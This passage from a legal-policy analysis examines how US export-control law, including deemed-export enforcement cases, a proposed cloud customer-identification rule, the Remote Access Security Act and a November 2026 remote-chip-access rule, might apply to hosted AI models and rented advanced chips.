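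The Shenzhen employee logged in from abroad to a computer in California, much as a chatbot user might, and the server sent back controlled drawings. BIS would have had a much weaker case if Intevac's server had returned only the answer to a calculation, particularly after the agency's 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts. The Intevac order therefore supports a licence requirement for downloading a model's weights and for replies that contain controlled technology, but it gives little support to the idea that every session releases the model.

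Maxim Integrated Products, a chipmaker in Sunnyvale, took much longer to apply for a licence. It hired a Chinese employee in July 2001 but did not apply to share electronics technology with that person until June 2004. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Maxim Integrated Products, Inc* (2008) shows that the company kept releasing the technology while it waited, which brought an additional charge of acting with knowledge. An employer that applies for a licence has effectively acknowledged that it may need one, so it is dangerous to leave the employee's access open in the meantime.

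BIS also charged Maxim over an Iranian employee who worked with telecommunications technology under ECCN 5E992. Colleagues from most other countries could have seen that technology without a licence. Three of the 34 charges concerned these two employees, and the rest concerned shipments of circuits to China, Russia, Ukraine and Estonia. Maxim disclosed the violations and paid $192,000 for all of them.

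The rule can also apply to citizens of friendly countries. Between 2003 and 2007, Ingersoll Machine Tools of Rockford, Illinois, released technology for fibre placement machines and five-axis milling machines to Italian and Indian nationals on its staff. Fibre placement machines lay down strips of composite material to build parts such as aircraft structures. The United States controlled both technologies partly for national security reasons, and required licences even for Italy, a NATO ally.

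Ingersoll paid $126,000 in six instalments under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Ingersoll Machine Tools, Inc* (2008). Its settlement agreement, unlike those of Intevac and Maxim, mentions no voluntary disclosure. The bureau's press release, *Illinois-Based Firm Settles Charges of Deemed Export Violations* (2008), credits its Chicago office with "outstanding work", so investigators may have found the case themselves.

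New Focus, a company in San Jose, discovered its deemed export violations by accident. US Customs had detained its shipments of amplifiers to the Czech Republic, Singapore and Chile because they lacked licences. While investigating those shipments with outside lawyers, the company found that two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee had seen controlled manufacturing technology. It paid $200,000 in 2004 to settle both the shipment and employee violations, according to FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule*.

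Together these four companies paid $633,000, and part of that was for ordinary shipments.

Lawyers often discuss 3D Systems alongside these cases, but its violations were ordinary exports. The South Carolina company's Quickparts business made parts to order. Customers uploaded their designs to a web portal or emailed them, and American staff forwarded some to an office in Guangzhou for price quotes. The files included controlled technology for spacecraft and military electronics. The company also kept a copy of its email server in Germany, and BIS counted the automatic transfer of controlled attachments to it as exporting.

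A customer noticed the problem in November 2015, told Quickparts, and reported it to the government. An agent from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited in April 2017, and the agency sent a warning letter the next day, yet the company continued to send controlled files to China as late as February 2018. In BIS's *Order Relating to 3D Systems Corporation* (2023), the company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $2,777,570 in a settlement that also covered shipments of metal powder. It had to commission two outside audits, and BIS suspended a three-year export ban on condition that it complied. The Justice Department (2023) announced parallel settlements of $20 million with the State Department and up to $4.54 million over government contracts.

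BIS held Quickparts responsible for where it sent its customers' files, even though the technology belonged to the customers. An AI provider that forwards customers' prompts to reviewers abroad could also be held responsible if a prompt contains a controlled drawing. The 2011 opinion that excused a cloud provider's foreign administrators might not protect it, because those administrators might merely have come across customers' files, whereas Quickparts deliberately sent them to China for its own business.

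Recent enforcement has concentrated on goods and software going to barred parties. BIS completed 53 administrative actions in fiscal year 2025 and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties, but its annual report does not describe any of the cases as a deemed export. Many involve airlines that flew American-made aircraft into Russia, or people convicted of smuggling guns. Cadence Design Systems accounted for $95 million of the penalties, for supplying chip design tools and technology to a Chinese military university under an alias. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List.

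The lack of deemed export cases could mean that employers follow the rule well, or that BIS rarely finds violations and quietly settles most of those it hears about. BIS's auditors have given good reasons to doubt that the agency knows which explanation is right.

### A professor in prison

The best-known prosecution for sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States was brought under the arms export rules, not BIS's regulations. The defendant, J. Reece Roth, was an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee who worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the flow of air over a wing. Roth let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with technical data from the project. He also took project material to China in 2006, although the university's export control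 officer had warned him that the rules covered the work.

A federal jury convicted Roth on 3 September 2008. BIS, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, listed the verdict in its enforcement summary as a case of deemed exports to Chinese and Iranian nationals. A judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. The court held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the technology was on the list of controlled arms.

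Roth went to prison while Intevac and Maxim paid modest fines in large part because a criminal case needs evidence of wilfulness, and Roth had ignored a direct warning. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone meant to break the law. An AI executive who kept serving foreign users after receiving a letter like Commerce's would be in a position comparable to Roth's, at least if a court agreed that the service was an export, but an engineer who unknowingly approved a foreign customer would not.

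The government did not charge the university. Universities seldom face deemed export cases, partly because the EAR exclude fundamental research. Roth's project fell outside the comparable exclusion in the arms rules because the Air Force restricted it. Most BIS penalties against universities have been for sending things abroad. In 2021, Princeton agreed to pay $54,000 for shipping animal pathogens to foreign researchers without licences.

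### What the auditors found

GAO's 2002 review found gaps in how Commerce identified possible deemed export cases and monitored compliance with licences. Commerce had screened thousands of visa applications from people overseas in fiscal year 2001 and picked out 160 possible cases for its field offices to investigate. But it had not screened applications from people already in the United States who wanted to change to a work visa, and it could not readily track the outcomes of the 160 cases. Commerce also attached security conditions to almost every deemed export licence, but its staff did not regularly visit companies to check compliance.

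In February 2011, GAO again called for improvements, including better use of immigration records to identify foreign workers who might be receiving technology without a licence. The visa certification took effect the same month. It required employers to consider, before a worker arrived, whether a licence was needed, but it did not give BIS a way to check their answers.

Universities told GAO in 2020 that guidance from Commerce and the State Department did not adequately address issues they faced, such as how to decide when research counts as fundamental. GAO also reviewed compliance at nine universities and found weaknesses in areas such as risk assessment and training. It recommended better guidance and outreach. In June 2022, BIS began assigning agents to work with 20 universities that it considered at higher risk, and later extended the programme to 29.

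The 2024 inspector general's report shows that BIS had done little to oversee companies since 2002. The auditors sampled 76 of the 17,801 licences that BIS had approved for China over five years and found none that broke the rules. But for releases that needed no application, BIS relied partly on companies to track which foreign nationals could see advanced chip technology, and senior officials acknowledged that they had no programme to assess whether the companies' tracking systems worked.

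The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked BIS in October 2023 to consider a plan for reducing this risk. BIS declined at first, but in August 2024 it accepted a recommendation to take proactive steps and said it was planning more outreach to the companies concerned. BIS does not learn which employers are careless through outreach, though it may help those that are already careful.

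### An employee and an account holder

BIS's cases against employers all involved someone the company had hired. American employers must inspect documents that establish a new employee's identity and right to work, and a visa petition adds details of the job. By contrast, a model provider may have only an email address and a payment method for an API account. The account can belong to a student or to a company with ten thousand staff, and a business that builds an application on the model may send requests from people whose names the provider never learns.

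A customer has personnel records showing its users' nationalities only if it is an employer, like the organisations that Commerce approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June. A licence requirement could make such a customer responsible for controlling its staff's access, which would fit past enforcement fairly well. It would not work for individual subscribers, because they do not get access through an employer that holds such records.

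Nationality rules are even harder to apply to hosted models. Maxim could learn from its own records that an employee was Iranian, although discrimination law limits how employers may use such information. AI providers generally do not record their users' citizenship, as Anthropic's shutdown showed. The lack of records would also undermine voluntary disclosure, on which BIS has relied heavily. After Customs stopped its amplifiers, New Focus could review its staff and identify who had needed a licence. A provider that had never asked about citizenship could not do this even if it wanted to cooperate, and an auditor would have no citizenship records to inspect.

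The employers' cases also involved technology that could be found on the control list. Ingersoll could look up its machine technology under ECCN 1E001 and see that sharing it with an Italian required a licence. AI providers have had no such entry to consult about their users. The entry for model weights that existed until November 2026 did not restrict hosted access, and Commerce's June letter named two models instead of relying on that entry. Naming the models does not help a provider decide which replies contain controlled technology.

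Of the features of employer cases, the continuing relationship carries over best to hosted models. Many people use the same account for months, and a provider can log what they ask and what the model answers. These logs could give investigators better evidence than they had against Intevac, where BIS relied on a password and what it allowed the Russian employee to do, especially if the alleged export was a particular reply. But the logs don't show who was using the account, and a user who loses one account can open another more easily than an engineer can return to the same office under a different identity.

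BIS officials told the inspector general that companies already had good reason to restrict access to chip technology, because a leak could threaten their survival. AI companies have similarly strong commercial reasons to keep foreign rivals from copying their model weights. But they sell hosted access, so they want as many people as possible to have it. BIS can reasonably expect a company to protect its secrets without much supervision, but not to be as willing to turn away paying customers.

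The licensing system would also have to handle far more applications. If a model had 100 million users and only one in a thousand needed a licence, BIS would receive 100,000 applications, because it requires a separate one for each foreign person. That is more than three times as many as all the applications it processed in 2025, and more than 60 times the likely deemed export total for 2022. Even if BIS could maintain its average processing time in 2025, these users would each wait about two months for a licence.

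## The proposed duty on cloud providers to identify foreign customers

A duty to identify customers would avoid that queue, because providers could meet it without waiting for BIS to approve each user. On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed such a duty for American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power on which customers run their own software. The proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require these companies to verify who their foreign customers are, report those who train certain large AI models, and cut off people or countries that Commerce names.

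Commerce was mainly worried about hackers abroad who briefly rent American servers, carry out an attack, and move to other servers before investigators can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record their customers' identities, which leaves investigators with no useful records to demand.

### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, as the National Law Review notes. Both rely on IEEPA, the main sanctions statute. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden told Congress that his order was a further step to address the emergency over foreign cyberattacks first declared in 2015.

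Order 13984 directs Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records about them. It also lets Commerce restrict accounts linked to malicious activity. Order 14110 added a reporting requirement for AI training and directed Commerce to require American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers also verify customers.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left his own earlier order, Order 13984, in place. The identification programme and the power to restrict accounts are therefore still authorised by an executive order, but the training reports are not. The legal basis for rules on foreign resellers is less clear. Order 13984 requires Commerce to specify how providers should verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", which might justify some checks on a reseller's customers, but the explicit instruction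 about foreign resellers was in the revoked order.

Because the proposed rule relies on IEEPA, Commerce would not have to show that anyone had exported anything, which would avoid the dispute over "release". But a company could challenge a final rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the exemption that protects BIS's export controls from ordinary court review covers only functions under ECRA.

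### Deciding who is foreign

A provider would first have to determine whether a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rest of the identification programme would not apply to the account.

The cloud proposal, like section 744.6 of the EAR, counts "any person located in the United States" as a US person, whatever their nationality. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California is therefore a foreign person under the deemed export rule but a US person under the cloud proposal. If a Delaware company had a 30% owner in Shanghai, the provider would have to verify him, but if he moved to San Jose on a temporary visa, he would become a US person and the provider could stop treating him as foreign.

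The proposal would therefore be of limited help in enforcing a deemed export order. If Anthropic had run this programme in June 2026, it would have known much more about its customers abroad, but not which customers in the United States were foreign persons under the EAR. Commerce designed the programme to help investigators find people overseas, and location is a sensible test for that purpose.

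Location is not always easy to establish either. A provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check anyone who claims to be a US person, because a hacker could lie about it. Commerce asked the public whether the information it planned to require would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from others. It also described the scope of the collection inconsistently. The preamble has providers gather basic details from all prospective customers, while the text of the rule requires the full set only from foreign ones. In practice, a provider would have to ask every prospective customer for some information to find out who is foreign.

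### What the provider collects and checks

Suppose a small software company in Estonia wants to rent a server from a provider in Virginia. Before opening the account, the provider would have to obtain:

- the company's name, including any other names it trades under, its principal place of business and the country under whose law it is organised
- the places from which it will use the server
- its beneficial owners' names and identifying details
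- its means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses it uses to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

Commerce left passport and other national identification numbers off the list because it considered checking them unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The list also omits nationality and date of birth.

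The provider would then verify this information through documents, other methods, or both. It could choose any methods that gave it a "reasonable belief" that it knew each customer's true identity. A provider that sells expensive clusters of AI chips might ask for company records and an owner's passport, while one that rents cheap web servers might rely on databases and payment checks. Commerce did not specify which combination would be sufficient for either.

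Each provider would need written rules for failed identity checks, covering when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use while it keeps trying to verify the customer, and when to close the account. It would also need a way to help honest customers who fail the checks or whose identities have been stolen. After sign-up, customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically check that its information was still accurate.

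The provider would keep the customer's details, a copy or description of any documents it relied on, the results of its checks, and an explanation of how it resolved discrepancies. It would have to hold these records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, and limit access to staff who needed them.

### How banks do it

The Commerce Department took much of its proposal from banking law. American banks have had to run customer identification programmes since 2003, and the cloud proposal reuses their "reasonable belief" standard, the choice between verifying identity with documents or by other methods, and the requirement for written rules on what to do when a check fails. The two sets of rules differ in what information must be collected and when.

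| | Bank rules | Cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the company verifies | New customers, American or foreign | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners |
| Details it collects | Name, address, date of birth and an identification number, such as a foreigner's passport number | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone and internet addresses |
| When it verifies them | Within a reasonable time after opening the account | Before opening the account |
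| How long it keeps identity details | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |

A bank usually has a government-issued number to check, so it gets better evidence of who a person is than a cloud provider would. The cloud provider would get better evidence of what the account holder did online, which suits hacking investigations because a pattern of logins may be more useful than a name, particularly a false one.

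Banks must also check new customers against any terrorist lists the government designates for the purpose, and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The proposed identification rules do not require cloud providers to screen customers against lists, although Commerce assumed in its cost estimates that they would check government lists of known malicious actors. Commerce also asked whether to make providers report warning signs, but did not include that duty in the general programme.

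The comparison with banks is reasonable as a matter of procedure, but it doesn't show that the programme would work as well for servers. Money launderers eventually need to get their money back, which gives investigators a trail to follow. But a hacker who loses a rented server loses little and can rent another under a new identity.

### Certificates, resellers and exemptions

A provider would send Commerce a form describing how it verifies foreign customers and detects malicious activity. The form would also state how many customers the provider has, list its foreign resellers, and give details of every foreign customer's account it had been unable to verify, including when it would close the account. Each year the provider would confirm that it had reviewed and updated the programme, counted its failed verifications and recorded how it resolved them. Commerce could assess the provider's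 compliance, request an audit and demand a copy of the programme, which the provider would have to supply within ten days.

Each foreign reseller would need its own programme, which the American provider would certify to Commerce every year. The provider would have to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed a problem. An American reseller would itself count as a provider, though it could adopt the programme of the company whose service it resells. Commerce said it would not count a foreign subsidiary of an American provider as an American provider, because several companies had argued that doing so would go beyond Order 13984.

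A provider that broke these rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Providers could earn an exemption from the identification programme by showing Commerce that they already deter abuse. An applicant would have to identify warning signs of malicious use, look for them and respond, for example by monitoring the account, restricting how the customer pays or closing the account. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the applicant's plan for doing this. Commerce would also consider whether the provider supervised its resellers, helped law enforcement and joined an industry group to share information about threats. It could revoke the exemption at any time.

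This option would be easier to apply to hosted AI than the identity checks, because an AI provider can usually see what users ask the model to do and may already run classifiers. But if a company blocks suspicious requests without knowing who sent them, investigators have less to work with when the same person returns under another name.

### Reports on foreign customers who train models

The reporting duty would apply when a provider knows that a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the EAR. The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. It would also have to report any security incidents affecting weights or source code in the previous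 four years, and how the customer protects the trained weights. Providers exempt from the identification programme would still have to report.

Commerce planned to issue separate interpretive rules defining which models were large enough to require a report. Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of more than 10^26 operations and a minimum size for the computing cluster. BIS later used the same 10^26 figure for ECCN 4E091. A foreign customer who rented a server to run an existing model, or to train a small one, would not trigger a report.

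One of Commerce's examples shows how the duty to report could arise partway through a job. An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign one, and the planned model falls below the threshold. During training, changes to the procedure give the American company reason to believe that the finished model will meet the threshold, and it must then report the transaction.

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported customer identification but advised BIS not to require these reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Their advice was sound, because a foreign developer that did not want to disclose its plans to the U.S. government could rent computers from a provider in another country. The American provider would then lose the business, and the government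 would still not learn about the developer's plans.

### Cutting off a person or a country

Order 13984 also authorises two "special measures". Under the first, Commerce could ban or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person who has repeatedly used American IaaS for malicious cyber activity or supplied it to others who did. Under the second, it could do the same for foreign persons located in a country where a significant number of people use or resell American IaaS for such activity. The Treasury has had a similar power since 2001 to restrict foreign banks and countries that it considers a serious money-laundering concern.

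Commerce would have to consult six other senior officials or departments, including the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, and publish an unclassified explanation. Before restricting a country, it would consider how much malicious activity came from there, whether American investigators could get evidence through a legal assistance treaty, and the harm to legitimate business. A measure would last no more than a year unless Commerce extended it.

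The proposal is inconsistent about how quickly a measure would take effect. Commerce wrote in the preamble that this would happen 30 days after publication, but under the text of the rule no provider would have to act for 180 days, a notice period Anthropic did not have in June 2026. That delay would give both honest customers and hackers time to move.

The grounds for a special measure are narrower than the concerns behind the June order because they cover only malicious cyber activity, which means trying to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. Hacking by a government-backed group would qualify, but a foreign laboratory's use of a model for help with missile design would not.

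### Whether a model API counts as infrastructure

The proposal covers any service, including a free trial, that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". The customer typically controls the operating system and applications but not most of the hardware.

A rented server plainly fits the definition, because the customer chooses the operating system, installs programs and can use the machine to host a website, attack a hospital's network or train a model.

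A plain chat service does not fit the proposed definition, because the provider chooses both the model and the software that runs it. The user supplies only a prompt and has no control over the operating system. A prompt is more naturally an input to the provider's software, like a search query, although one could argue that a detailed prompt is a program written in English, since it can make the model behave in ways nobody planned. The same reasoning applies to an API. A developer may write software that calls the model, but that software runs on the developer's own machines or on a server rented elsewhere.

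The answer is less certain for a chat service that gives the model a temporary computer on which to run code. A user who can upload and run a script there is using the provider's processors to run software the provider did not define in advance. If the provider allows only short calculations in a locked-down environment, it can argue that running code is an incidental feature of a chat product. If users can install packages, store files and leave programs running, the service looks much more like a rented server.

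Fine-tuning, where a customer supplies examples to adjust an existing model, falls between using a chat service and renting a server. It is probably better read as supplying data to a predefined program, because the provider's own training program adjusts the model and the customer does not install software or gain control of the machine. Someone could still call the adjusted model software that is not predefined, since its weights did not exist before the customer sent the data. A service that lets customers upload and run their own models is closer to infrastructure.

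Fine-tuning might still trigger a training report. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it does not clearly limit reportable transactions to sales of IaaS. A cloud company that rents out servers and also fine-tunes a very large model for a foreign customer might therefore have to report the job. An AI developer that offers the same service but rents out no servers would not have to report it, because the developer would not be an IaaS provider.

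The text of the proposed rule, rather than its preamble, would bind providers, and it requires that customers be able to run their own software. Commerce made this definition less clear in the preamble. It wrote that IaaS includes all services where customers do not control the underlying hardware but pay someone else for access to it, and it gave content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution as examples. Customers of a basic proxy service do not install their own software. If access to someone else's hardware is enough, almost every service on the internet might be covered, including a model API.

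The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, objected that the definition lacked "a Coherent and Rational Scope". That criticism is fair. Companies had already disagreed about scope in 2021, when Commerce first asked for comments. Some wanted a rule broad enough to catch as much malicious activity as possible, while others wanted to exclude providers that offer only finished software or development platforms. Commerce replied that it had considered all the comments but did not say which providers the definition covered.

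Commerce could not easily extend a final rule to model APIs, because it copied its definition of covered services from Order 13984. To cover ordinary chat users, Commerce would probably need a new executive order or a different legal authority. It would also face the argument that chatbot answers are informational materials, which IEEPA protects.

### Costs and objections

Commerce estimated that companies would together spend between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with start-up costs spread over ten years. The range is wide largely because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate covers about 25 providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell IaaS.

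The high estimate may still be too low for big providers. It includes about $71.5 million a year for checking new accounts, or roughly $39,000 for each of the 1,837 companies. Commerce assumed that collecting, verifying and recording a customer's details would take an average of 20 minutes. If a manager's time costs about $118 an hour, roughly double the average wage for the job, $39,000 pays for about 1,000 checks. Each of the four companies that dominate the market may open far more foreign accounts than that in a year. The estimate would also be of little use for a popular chat service, which can gain 1,000 users very quickly.

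Commerce also seems to have miscalculated its own costs. It estimated them at $409,200, assuming that two employees would each spend ten hours reviewing each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000. Commerce did not estimate the value of the benefits because it could not count the attacks the rule might prevent.

The most serious objection is that the people Commerce most wants to identify are the best at avoiding identification. Some commenters made this point in 2021. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the government's goal but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. A state intelligence service can obtain a stolen passport or set up a company with a plausible owner. Honest customers would still have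 to hand over personal information that thieves might steal from the provider.

Feldgoise and Dohmen called the identification requirement an important step despite its limitations. Even a false identity can be useful to investigators if the same card, telephone number or internet address appears on several accounts. Identity checks also make it slower and more expensive to replace an account. But a provider could collect much of this evidence without verifying anyone's identity, and Commerce believed that many already did. The case for mandatory verification depends on how much it would add to those records, and Commerce offered no measurement of that.

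In 2021, several companies asked Commerce to let each provider design checks to suit its own risks. When Commerce proposed this, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the "risk-based" standard gave providers too little guidance on what would comply. Both concerns are reasonable. A fixed list of documents would be easy to follow but would not suit every service, and under a flexible standard providers can't be sure officials will later accept their choices. Commerce could reduce this uncertainty by publishing sample programmes for different kinds of service.

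### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The rule is not in force and appears to be dormant. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and there is no sign that the Department of Commerce has issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three priority rules for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but does not include the cloud proposal.

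Summaries of Commerce's wider agenda also suggest that the customer identification rule is a low priority. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) listed a planned rule on cloud computing products, but that was part of a separate project on the security of the technology supply chain. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026) did not list the customer identification rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. Both summaries are selective, so the omission does not prove that Commerce has abandoned the rule.

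BIS has been willing to require customer checks elsewhere. Miller & Chevalier notes that a January 2025 rule on the chip supply chain included a "Know Your Customer" vetting form. Order 13984 would still allow Commerce to finish the identification programme for cloud providers, but it directs Commerce only to propose regulations, which Commerce has already done. In November 2026, BIS instead used its export control powers to address foreign customers renting advanced chips remotely.

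## Rules on renting advanced chips from a distance

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may still be able to rent one. For example, its engineers could log in from Shanghai to use a chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. From October 2022, American rules restricted sales of these chips to China but did little to restrict such rentals, because BIS had decided in its 2009 cloud opinion that supplying computing capacity was a service. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

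Someone who rents a chip remotely is much like someone who uses a hosted AI model, since both benefit from an item they never receive. Congress has considered a general power to control remote access, which could extend to models. BIS has instead put conditions on the chips, which is legally safer but covers much less.

### The Remote Access Security Act

ECRA lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, along with certain activities of US persons. The Remote Access Security Act would extend these powers to remote access. The bill essentially defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

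The bill would not itself require any licences, so BIS would still have to decide by rule which items and users needed one. But those rules might cover models as well as chips, because ECRA's "items" include software and technology. A French student in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia is a foreign person accessing an item from another location. Commerce would no longer have to argue that her session reveals the weights. A provider could still argue that she has access only to the model's answers, but Commerce could much more easily argue that she has access to a model she runs than that she has learned how it is built. The definition would not cover an American using the same model in Paris, because he is not a foreign person.

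The Senate's text is narrower, which could determine whether the law covers hosted models. If the final definition covered only items on the Commerce Control List, for example, the law could not reach hosted models until BIS relisted model weights, whose entry (ECCN 4E091) it removed in November. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Senate had passed either version. If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

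Both sides of the dispute over hosted access can cite the bill. A company challenging an order like the June 2026 letter could argue that the House would not have voted to add remote access to ECRA if "export" already included it. The government could answer that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt, and that the bill would only confirm a power BIS had chosen not to use.

The vote is weak evidence for either position. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court warned against inferring what an earlier Congress meant from the actions of a later one, especially when the later proposal never became law. The challenger has better evidence in ECRA, which does not mention remote use, and in the advisory opinions where BIS decided that cloud services were not exports.

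The government's legal position is much stronger when a chip is sent abroad. In May 2025, BIS warned in a policy statement that a company might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if the company knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for firms headquartered in China, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS did not need a new statute for that, because sending the chips abroad was already an export. The bill would therefore add most to the government's authority where nothing is shipped, such as when a foreign customer uses a chip or a model that stays in the United States.

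### Customer checks as a condition of a chip licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also addressed remote access in its January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The revision allows case-by-case approval of licence applications for certain chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200, which BIS had previously expected to refuse. One condition is that the recipient checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users who are located in certain countries of concern or have a parent company headquartered there.

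BIS has adopted this customer identification duty, unlike the 2024 proposal for cloud providers. It applies only to companies that want these chips, so BIS didn't need to define an industry or estimate how many firms it would affect. A Chinese data centre that does not want to check its customers can avoid the duty by going without the chips.

The condition is hard to enforce because the customer records are in China, where American officials cannot easily inspect them, and data centre operators there have little reason to report their own clients. BIS can refuse the next licence if it learns of a problem, but it may depend on the exporter or on intelligence agencies to find out.

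### Who wrote the November rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments, here until 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

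Who wrote the rule probably does not affect its legal force, because Commerce issued it under its own powers. It may matter in practice, because BIS staff will have to answer companies' questions about wording that other officials chose.

### What section 744.24 requires

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or computers that contain them, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give certain companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". These are companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case.

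Under the knowledge standard, chip sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking questions when they suspect, for example, that a Malaysian data centre has large Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries.

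A volume is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, an engineer takes the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies this by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If the chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use for AI, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,824. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s:

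12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS included an exception for small shipments that let each recipient receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold, but it limited the chips a company could receive, not the computing power a data centre could rent out.

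A cluster of 758 H100s is small compared with those developers use to train leading models. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS once used in its control on model weights. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s. The rule therefore also covers customers who want to train modest models or run existing ones.

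TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week seems to exceed the threshold. One that rents 700 for a year seems to stay below it, even though it can do about 45 times as much computing. A limit on total operations would track the risk more closely, but the data centre would have to measure each customer's use, whereas it can read the number of chips from the contract.

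The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including through digital connections. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined total of about 15.8 million TPP exceeds it if the sites are linked.

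It is less clear whether to count customers separately or together. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre are individually below the threshold but exceed it together. In its background explanation, BIS refers to access for "an entity" when describing the exporter's duty, but for "companies" when describing the data centre's. The word "aggregate" suggests adding the customers together, and a cautious operator would do so. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing power for these customers separate, and identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comments.

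### The test by headquarters and parent company

The headquarters test already applied to chip exports before November. In June 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS's promise not to enforce that rule did not suspend it. Before November, exporters therefore needed a licence to send the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a neighbouring company without one. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing rule.

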